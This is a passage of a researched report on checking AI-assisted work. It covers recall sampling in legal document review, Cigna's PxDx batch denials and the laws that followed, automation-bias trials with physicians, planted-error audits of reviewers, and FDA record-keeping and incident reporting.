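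Two of the five authors, Grossman and Gordon Cormack, developed the rival tool that performed better in the study, so the comparison deserves some caution. Their criticism of elusion tests is better supported, because the tests leave out reviewers' mistakes whichever tool a party uses.

A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, described in Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, found a similar problem in a review of 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. Twenty-four people worked with a trained classifier, and their elusion test put recall at 100%. When an expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, the estimate fell to 64%. Reviewers had wrongly rejected responsive documents, and the classifier had learned from those mistakes. The expert found only 73 responsive documents, so the interval around the 64% estimate is wide, roughly 53% to 74%, but still far below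 100%.

In the same study, a generative AI tool found 88% of the responsive documents. After the blind coding, the researchers showed the expert the AI's reasons for marking some documents responsive that the expert had rejected. The expert changed ten of these decisions. Cameron points out that nobody can tell whether the AI's reasons corrected the expert or merely persuaded them, and that the researchers did not test whether such reasons could also lead the expert to reverse correct "responsive" decisions.

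Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second look of this kind whenever the expert and the original review disagree, with a log of every change. This can catch real mistakes, but it can also reintroduce automation bias into a blind test. A party should first report recall from the blind answers, then how much the later changes affected it.

### Whether a court will order the test

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that courts required Broiler-style samples of all three groups in lawsuits over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices. The defendants had proposed elusion tests alone. In the insulin case, the judge was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' method but doubted that the defendant's would produce a reliable recall figure.

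The plaintiffs in Schulte v. LinkedIn, by contrast, could not obtain even LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its document error rate or the number of people checking its AI. The judge considered their request an inquiry into the discovery process itself, and such an inquiry requires evidence of a "specific deficiency", according to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). According to ACEDS, the only deficiency the plaintiffs identified was the size of the document population, which was 204,444.

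A blind sample is one of the best ways for the requesting party to find a specific deficiency. If the parties haven't negotiated such a test, the requesting party has to look for other signs, such as an email that mentions an attachment nobody produced.

### The peanut protocol

The Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020) uses much of the same wording as the Broiler order but a different sample:

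| | Broiler Chicken | Peanut Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Three, or two without software | Two: responsive and not responsive |
| Sample of documents marked responsive | 500 | 300 |
| Sample of the rest | 2,500 | Enough for a 3-point margin on recall, up to 2,500 |
| Who settles disputes | Special master | The court |

The peanut protocol sets its margin for recall, the figure the parties care about, while the Cerebras margin applies to elusion. The peanut protocol could save a lot of work when a small sample is enough. But for the collection of 550,000 documents, a 3-point margin would require a sample of about 5,100 rejected documents. The party would stop at 2,500, leaving a margin of about 4.2 points, the same as under the Broiler protocol.

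Combining the rejected documents into one group simplifies the test, which still counts reviewers' mistakes. However, the results table no longer separates those mistakes from the software's, so a party that fails the test has to investigate further to learn what to fix.

The order also tells the party to mix the 300 documents marked responsive with the sample of rejected documents so that the expert cannot tell the two apart. But the party cannot calculate how many rejected documents to sample until the expert has coded the 300, and an expert who codes those first could easily guess where they came from. The party could avoid this by using an earlier quality check to estimate the sample size.

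Both protocols assume that the collection was complete when the review began, so they do not count documents that search terms had already removed. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, gives an example in which search terms and software each achieve 70% recall, so the party finds only 49% of the responsive documents. The plaintiffs proposed also sampling 1,500 documents that the search terms had excluded. Francis, the special master, considered it unreasonable to measure only the software stage but did not require the defendants to adopt the plaintiffs' whole method.

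### Missed documents that matter

Critics object that recall gives a vital email the same weight as a routine newsletter.

The Broiler order partly addresses this. It describes recall of about 70% to 80%, measured by a blind expert, as consistent with an adequate review but not decisive. Lower recall may be acceptable if the missed documents are duplicates or add little, while a review with higher recall may still be inadequate if the documents it missed reveal something new. The opponent therefore receives the missed documents as well as the percentage.

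Reading the sampled documents helps only if they include important ones. Suppose software excluded 10,000 responsive documents, and 20 of them are crucial. The sample contains one in every 200 excluded documents, so the chance that it includes any of the 20 is only about 10%. Otherwise, both sides would see no sign of a serious problem.

The party could ask the expert to mark important documents as well as responsive ones. If 60 of the 450 responsive documents in the first sample were important, and two of the 75 missed ones were also important, the review would have found about 6,000 important documents and missed about 400. Recall for important documents would be 94%, but because this estimate is based on only two missed documents, the true figure could be as low as about 81%.

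Software that learns continuously offers another check, because it shows reviewers the most promising documents first. Francis suggests looking at the last batches before the review stops. If they contain only trivial documents, there is little reason to continue, but if they contain important ones, the party should keep going. This check can't find documents of a kind the software never learned to recognise, such as emails in which employees use a nickname for a competitor. Lawyers need to search the discard pile for those, using names, dates and events from the case. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) similarly pairs a quantitative assessment with a qualitative one.

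### Language models that change their answers

Cameron argues in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* that the same prompt can produce materially different results an hour later. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the variation as minor and say that suitably configured models are more consistent than human teams.

This dispute does not affect a blind sample, because the sample tests the classifications the party actually used to decide what to produce. If the party saved them, the recall estimate remains valid for that production even if the model later behaves differently, but it does not apply to a new run. Ahmadia and colleagues advise that a new validation may be necessary if the prompt, the model or the documents change substantially.

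The party can often reuse the expert's work, because whether a document is responsive does not depend on the model. Suppose a language model made all the exclusions in the Broiler example, and the party then runs an updated version on the same 3,000 documents. The new version finds 20 of the 50 responsive documents that the old one excluded, but misses 10 of the 450 that the review had found. Each of the 20 represents 200 documents and each of the 10 represents 100, so the review would find 4,000 more and lose 1,000. If nothing else changed, recall would rise from 75% to 80%. The party can reuse the sample this way only if nobody used it to improve the prompt.

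Cameron's other objection, that recall measures only whether the right documents ended up in the production, is harder to answer. Lawyers also use language models to summarise documents, build chronologies and explain privilege claims, and a model with high recall may still over-summarise. An expert can check a blind sample of summaries too, but would need to record what is wrong or missing in each one, because "responsive" and "not responsive" do not describe those faults.

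## Detecting forms completed without a real review

A blind sample can show that a review missed many errors, but not whether the reviewers looked for them. One reviewer may have read every case carefully but had poor instructions, while another marked cases "no problems" without reading them. Better instructions would help only the careful reviewer.

A form can be completed without a real review in several ways. Batch approval lets a reviewer sign off dozens of cases with one click, and the software puts the reviewer's name and a time on each. Reviewers can paste the same reason into every form. If a form opens with "no problems found" already selected, a reviewer who changes nothing records a favourable finding. An employer may also assign more cases than anyone could read. A target of 300 forms in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each, without breaks, so even honest reviewers will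 complete some forms without a real review.

### Cigna's PxDx denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours if each request had taken two minutes.

The doctors were using a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers the test. When the two don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told the reporters that medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

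Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter with a medical director's signature, Cigna called the test not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

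Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the denials were right.

Cigna replied that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, medical directors review the mismatches, and a patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also denied that the process involves algorithms or AI. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) complained of an "inaccurate portrayal" of PxDx.

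Much of this reply doesn't address the complaint. The 94% figure covers claims that the software paid without a doctor, but the 1.2-second figure is about claims that doctors denied. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. A better defence is that comparing a code with a published list may need no medical judgement. In that case, an honest letter would say that software had found a mismatch, and would not carry the signature of a doctor who had not looked at the case.

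The reporters spotted the problem without special tools. Cigna already sent each medical director a monthly scorecard of PxDx cases, so its managers had the figures they needed to ask whether anyone was reading the claims.

### The lawsuits and the new state laws

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' use of the PxDx algorithm satisfied that promise. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the order, a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

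At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order is not a finding that Cigna's doctors worked this way. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

In the case against Cigna, a company medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate, detailed letter. Three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter and offered no evidence to contradict the officer's statement, so they could not sue over PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claims.

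In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs proposed to request class-action status on 29 October, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

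State legislatures have moved faster. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, and six more with earlier laws. The table lists some of the duties on human reviewers. Washington's wording comes from National Law Review and Arizona's from Fox News.

| Law | In force | What the human reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
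| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Evaluate the specific clinical issues |
| Arizona HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | Conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment" |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | Make the final decision; a denial must name the criteria |
| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | Review a medical necessity denial before it goes out |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | Review and approve the denial |

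Some laws, such as Nebraska's LB 77, only forbid insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer could try to satisfy such a law by having a doctor click "approve", since the AI's output would then formally no longer be the only basis. Texas closed this loophole with SB 815, which prohibits automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association. Arizona requires a written denial, with an explanation, from a licensed medical director, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The patient can dispute that explanation, but a medical director could paste the same one into thousands of letters.

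Whether a law covers a tool can also depend on how it defines AI. If Cigna is right that PxDx only matches codes, a law limited to AI might not cover it. Georgia's law avoids this problem by including "other software tools". The older California statute in the Cigna lawsuit also avoids it, because it allows only a licensed and competent health professional to deny a request on medical grounds, whatever software the insurer uses.

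Maryland requires insurers to report their denials every quarter, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. This could expose a new system that suddenly denies far more claims, but it would miss doctors who stop reading while the number of denials stays the same.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Doctors who open the file and spend several minutes on a case may still accept wrong advice. The FDA raises this concern in its guidance on decision-support software, but Cooley points out that the guidance supports it only with a 2004 aerospace article. Researchers have since tested directly whether doctors accept wrong advice.

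*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

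Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been closer to 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

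The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. Even so, the physicians missed some of the errors despite their training.

An earlier study of mammograms found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong, which is probably a higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

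*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports far less harm from a model that was seldom wrong. In a randomised trial with pathologists, the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers classified 12 observations as harm from adopting an AI error, or one for every ten wrong predictions. Harm was low mostly because the model made few errors, so a hospital cannot assume its reviewers would do as well with a weaker model.

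### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often add sources so that users can check a language model's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered a question alone, saw the model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

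Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong. The results depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the model's answer when only the model was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
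| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking citations usually helped, because the model was right more often when the citations supported its answer. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. That result is based on small numbers, and some wrong answers may have been more convincing for reasons other than their citations. Still, if the only question on a form is "Do the sources support the answer?", a conscientious reviewer could approve a mistake. The form should also include a question about whether anything in the case contradicts the answer.

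Explanations do not reliably solve this problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the clinicians saw visual explanations.

### Testing ways to make reviewers think

Many people recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians in the dermatology study did so, yet when the model was wrong, they abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. The study had no comparison group that saw the model's answer immediately, so it is impossible to tell how many more they would have abandoned without this step. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a similar procedure. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong.

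The wider evidence is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement or wait for the recommendation has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations. But three such methods failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Even if recording initial answers changes nobody's behaviour, an auditor can use them to count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer. A hospital could get much of this benefit with little extra work by requiring an initial answer for one case in 20.

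Having to justify a decision worked better in a classroom experiment. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a data analysis proposal. Four were flawed, including one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, those who only had to choose which suggestions to use accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%. The students who wrote reasons also accepted more of the good suggestions, 86% compared with 81%.

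Many of the written reasons were superficial, so the benefit may have come from pausing to write rather than from deep analysis. The effect could also wear off with repetition, since a doctor who has already overridden 30 alerts that day is in a very different position from a student who justifies eight decisions once.

Another approach is to show the reviewer evidence for and against each possibility without recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this with 290 members of the public, who decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who explored the evidence, people who received a recommendation and people without AI. Decisions took 48.5 seconds each when people explored the evidence, compared with 28.9 when they received a simple recommendation. At 300 cases a day, the extra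 20 seconds would add more than an hour and a half.

The time spent exploring the evidence had some benefit. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they answered "yes", while those who explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. A lower standard could matter a great deal in fraud investigations, where a mistaken "yes" is a false accusation. But the participants were solving word puzzles, and investigators might behave differently.

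Slowing people down can help at the right moment. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced ten-second pause after the recommendation reduced over-reliance among people who trusted the AI highly. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation did not improve the decisions of people with low trust.

Warning physicians about individual cases had a more encouraging result in one trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in the advice for three. According to the abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these warnings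 scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the warnings together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The physicians may also have moved some of their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light. If all the models make the same mistake, a green light could make physicians less likely to notice it.

### Whether completing a form changes outcomes

Surgeons have argued about a similar question for over a decade. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team is supposed to confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

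Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied 3,733 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined over 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in Ontario, comparing the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with the three months after. The provincial government had made hospitals report their checklist use publicly.

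| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario (2014) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals (2009) | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario (2014) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. Ontario's hospitals may therefore have had a modest benefit, but not the near-halving of deaths seen in the 2009 study.

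The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because teams did not really use it. Compliance was nearly perfect, but only according to the hospitals themselves. He thought that teams need training and time to adopt a checklist properly, and that three months was too short.

This explanation is plausible, but supporters could use it to excuse any form that fails. It is convincing only if someone has watched what the teams did. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at a US children's hospital. The hospital's records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first incision in all 142, but no team had carried out every item, and the average was 4 of 13.

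The Ontario study is still relevant to governments because it shows what happens when every hospital is required to use a checklist and report on it. Even if Leape was right about the cause, a high completion rate did not show that the policy was working. An organisation that introduces a review form should likewise measure the errors that get past review, rather than count completed forms as success.

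### Warning signs in the records

An auditor can compute several warning signs from the review records. In this invented example, five nurses check a chatbot's replies before patients receive them. The replies average 300 words, which take about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The auditor has planted eight errors among each nurse's cases.

| Nurse | Replies checked | Median time | Replies rejected | Comments that repeat an earlier one | Planted errors found |
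|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 95 seconds | 28 (7%) | 12% | 7 of 8 |
| B | 380 | 88 seconds | 23 (6%) | 70% | 6 of 8 |
| C | 410 | 40 seconds | 25 (6%) | 15% | 6 of 8 |
| D | 390 | 102 seconds | 4 (1%) | 20% | 5 of 8 |
| E | 420 | 9 seconds | 4 (1%) | 92% | 2 of 8 |

The counts of replies checked and rejected leave out the planted errors.

Nurse E could not have read most of the replies in nine seconds. Nurse C is also fast but finds most of the planted errors, perhaps because C skims standard paragraphs and concentrates on the medical advice. An auditor who ranked nurses by time alone would treat C as a problem and might overlook D.

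A long review time does not prove that the review was careful. Reviewers can leave a case open while doing something else, so the software should measure activity as well as elapsed time. Even real deliberation may not help. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when the stakes were higher, but tended to rely more on the AI even when it was wrong.

An auditor should compare rejection rates only between reviewers with similar cases, ideally assigned at random. Nurse D rejected 4 replies but would have rejected about 25 at the average rate of nurses A, B and C, a gap far too large to be due to chance. As with drug alerts, the rate alone does not show who is right, but an expert can find out by reading a sample of D's cases without seeing the decisions.

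Repeated comments are the easiest sign to misread. A nurse may paste "Add advice on when to call an ambulance" into many forms because the chatbot keeps leaving it out, so the auditor should check whether the comment fits each case. Varied comments are weak evidence of care, since a reviewer can ask a language model to write a different one every time.

The hospital could run a simple test of defaults by leaving the "safe to send" box blank for a random half of the cases and preselecting "yes" for the rest. If nurses approve 99% of replies with the preselected answer but only 93% without it, the default is probably causing some of the approvals. The auditor can also search the time stamps for batches, such as 50 approvals by one nurse within ten seconds.

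### Planted errors

Planting errors directly tests whether reviewers notice mistakes. Someone who knows the work alters a few outputs, mixes them with ordinary cases and keeps a list of them. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not which cases contain planted errors. In the example, 40 planted errors among 2,000 ordinary replies are few enough that the nurses are unlikely to become unusually alert.

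Together, the nurses found 26 of the 40 planted errors, or 65%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 50–78%. The hospital can conclude that its nurses miss a substantial share of errors like these, but it can't tell whether they miss a quarter or half. With 160 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to 57–72%.

Results for one reviewer are much less certain. Nurse E caught 2 of 8 planted errors, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 7% to 59%. Nurse A caught 7 of 8, which is consistent with a rate from 53% to 98%. Eight planted errors are too few to justify firing anyone. But E's short times and repeated comments also suggest that E isn't really reviewing, so a manager has good reason to talk to E, starting with the workload.

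The hospital can also use the result to estimate how many real errors got through. The nurses rejected 84 ordinary replies. If all 84 contained errors and the nurses found 65% of the real errors, there were about 129 errors in total, and about 45 reached patients. Given the interval for the detection rate, the number that reached patients could be from about 24 to 86.

This estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to notice as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. A tenfold overdose is easy to invent and spot, while the chatbot's real mistakes may be omitted warnings. Suppose the nurses found 18 of 20 wrong doses but only 8 of 20 omitted warnings. The overall figure would still be 65%, but the hospital would know from the separate counts what to change on the form. The hospital should base its planted errors on mistakes experts have found in earlier replies, in roughly the same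 proportions.

A reviewer who rejected everything would find every planted error, so the auditor also has to check how many rejected replies were sound. The software must also block every altered reply from reaching a patient, even if the nurse approves it, because any planted error the nurse misses could harm someone.

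## Keeping, correcting and disclosing the records

An auditor can compare nurses' review times, or reread the replies they rejected, only if the software saved them at the time. A useful record needs the reviewer's name, the time, the version of the system and the output exactly as it appeared on the screen. If somebody corrects the record, the software must keep the original entry. Software can capture most of this automatically, so keeping records takes little of the reviewer's time.

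### The FDA's rule on electronic records

The FDA's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR) has applied since 1997 to electronic records that other FDA regulations require, such as a device manufacturer's design review records. It does not generally apply to a hospital's override log, a bank's validation report or a law firm's coding, but any of these organisations could copy its requirements.

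In an invented hospital record, stroke-detection software raises no alert about a patient's scan, so the radiologist leaves the scan in the ordinary queue.

| Field | First entry | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Dr S. Malik | Dr S. Malik |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:40 | 14 September 2026, 11:25 |
| Software version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Output on screen | No alert (screen image saved) | No alert (same image) |
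| Decision | Routine; read in turn | Blocked artery; specialist called |
| Reason for change | None | Blockage visible on the full scan |

If the correction had overwritten the first entry, the record would show only that Malik found a blockage at 11:25 and called for help, so nobody could see the delay of an hour and three-quarters. Part 11 prevents this by requiring a computer-generated audit trail and forbidding changes that obscure earlier entries. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

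Part 11 does not require a reason for each change, but the FDA's rules for laboratory safety studies do, according to FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*. Later readers can check a recorded reason. Here, another radiologist could open the scan and see whether the blockage was as visible as Malik wrote.

A signature under Part 11 must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Someone who signs several records in one session must enter, for example, a user name and password for the first record and at least the password for each later one. This takes longer than approving 50 cases with one click, but the password only identifies the signer and doesn't show that they read the records.

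Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls the audit trail clause one of the most "under-implemented" requirements for these systems. Many companies log who changed what and when, and assume this is enough. According to The FDA Group's *Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, the FDA explained that an audit trail should generally cover actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself," so companies do not have to log every mouse click.

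The rule predates modern AI and does not explicitly require each record to include a model's version or output. Companies must keep a history of changes to their system documentation, so a reader could sometimes work out the version from the record's date. This method fails if a vendor updates a model without telling its customers.

Lenders can sometimes keep even less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, explains in *Comment for 1002.12* that a lender whose system decides mechanically may keep only the data it entered. That data is enough for a fixed scorecard, which always gives the same score for the same data, but not for a language model, whose answers can vary between runs.

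### How long to keep a record

The retention periods for device incident records come from eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*, where MDR stands for medical device reporting. The periods for loan records come from CFPB's *Record retention*.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's file on a device incident | Two years from the incident or the device's expected life, whichever is longer |
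| Hospital's file on a device incident | Two years from the incident |
| Consumer loan application | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant of its decision |
| Business loan application | Usually 12 months, but as little as 60 days for larger businesses |
| Document review in a federal lawsuit | No fixed period in the Federal Rules; an order or agreement can set one |

A lender that learns of an investigation or lawsuit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must keep the relevant records until the matter ends. Lawyers also have a practical reason to keep their coding, prompts and test samples until any appeals are over, since a judge may ask what inquiry they made before signing.

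These minimums can be too short for checking a model. The personal loan model described earlier used loans from 2018 to 2022, and a bank that deleted each application after 25 months could not have built it. A bank that defines default over a year would also need to keep automatic logs for longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum. But old records can expose patients' or borrowers' private information in a data breach, so an organisation should match the retention period to how long outcomes take to appear.

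### Events that reopen a review

A new model version is the most obvious reason to repeat a system review. Device manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance, but a hospital still needs to know whether its own tests apply to the version it now uses. If every record includes the version, the hospital can compare results before and after the update.

Performance can also drop, or turn out lower than expected, when the software has not changed. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023) reported on a study in which two FDA-cleared stroke programs did worse under certain local conditions than their manufacturers had reported. Suppose a manufacturer reports 90% sensitivity and a hospital's radiologists confirm 60 blockages in three months. The hospital would expect the software to miss about six. If it missed 13, the hospital should investigate, because software with 90% sensitivity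 would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

Complaints can reveal problems that an average hides. The eCFR's *Control of records* requires device manufacturers to keep records of how they reviewed and investigated complaints about possible failures. A manufacturer can skip an investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint, but it must record why. It is hard to judge whether two AI errors are similar. The person handling complaints may think two missed blockages are alike, although one patient had unusual arteries and the other's hospital had just bought a new scanner.

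The first year after launch deserves particular attention. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. 43% of the recalls came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device.

Reopening a review can mean checking old outputs as well as retesting the system. If a hospital discovers that its chatbot has been giving wrong advice about blood thinners, it has to find the patients who received that advice, which it can do only if it saved the replies.

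### From a missed blockage to an FDA report

In the stroke example, a neurologist notes on the day of the scan that the delay probably worsened the patient's brain damage. This counts as a serious injury that the device may have contributed to, so it starts a series of deadlines:

| Date | What happens | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | The neurologist records the injury and its likely link to the delay | Hospital reports to the manufacturer within 10 work days, by 28 September |
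| 28 September | The manufacturer receives the report | Manufacturer reports to the FDA within 30 calendar days, by 28 October |
| 1 October | The manufacturer finds that version 3.2 fails with one make of scanner and needs urgent action | Manufacturer reports to the FDA within 5 work days, by 8 October |
| 12 November | The hospital supplies scanner settings that the first report lacked | Manufacturer sends a supplement within 30 calendar days, by 12 December |

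The Code of Federal Regulations sets the hospital's deadline in *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply*. If the patient had died, the hospital would also have had to report directly to the FDA. *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* requires a five-day report only when an event needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or when the FDA has asked for one in writing. Without the discovery on 1 October, the FDA might not have heard about the injury for 44 days.

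Under *21 CFR Part 803*, a hospital becomes aware of an event when its medical staff do, so waiting for its risk manager to read the file does not extend the reporting deadline. A manufacturer usually becomes aware of an event when any of its employees does.

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the manufacturer to investigate the cause and include in its report anything it could learn by contacting the hospital. Malik's record shows the software version, what was on the screen and how long the patient waited. The manufacturer might never have connected the injury to version 3.2 if the hospital had saved only the final diagnosis.

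The manufacturer may argue that software with 90% sensitivity is bound to miss some blockages and that nothing malfunctioned. It must record that reasoning in its incident file, along with any other deliberations about whether to report. FDA staff can inspect the file and challenge a decision not to report.

### What incident reports can prove

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons track their instruments during sinus operations. According to Reuters, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before AI was added to the device in 2021. The FDA then received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

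The increase is worth investigating, but it does not show that AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used the system more often, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal link. A record of what the AI displayed at the moment of each injury would be much better evidence of whether it was the cause than a count of reports.

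In one of the lawsuits, a patient alleges that an artery burst during an operation in May 2023 and that blood landed on a representative of Acclarent, the company that sold TruDi. Under the rule on awareness, if a manufacturer's own employee sees something like this, the 30-day deadline starts without any report from the hospital. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system.

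Manufacturers also investigate reports about their own products. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Outsiders cannot check whether Medtronic is right without the underlying records.

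### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The same problem arises in litigation, where the party that holds the records also has an interest in the result. In January 2022, LinkedIn Premium subscribers sued LinkedIn, alleging that it had monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. The discovery protocol in the case, which ACEDS dates to 2023, required each side to disclose whether it would use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out nonresponsive documents, but did not mention generative AI.

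On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn disclosed 25 search strings and its plan to run Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, on the documents those searches found. The plaintiffs asked for more information eight days later. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn then explained that it had used no training set and that the AI would make the final decisions on responsiveness. It said people would check samples from each responsiveness category, which left most of the 204,444 documents without a human check for responsiveness.

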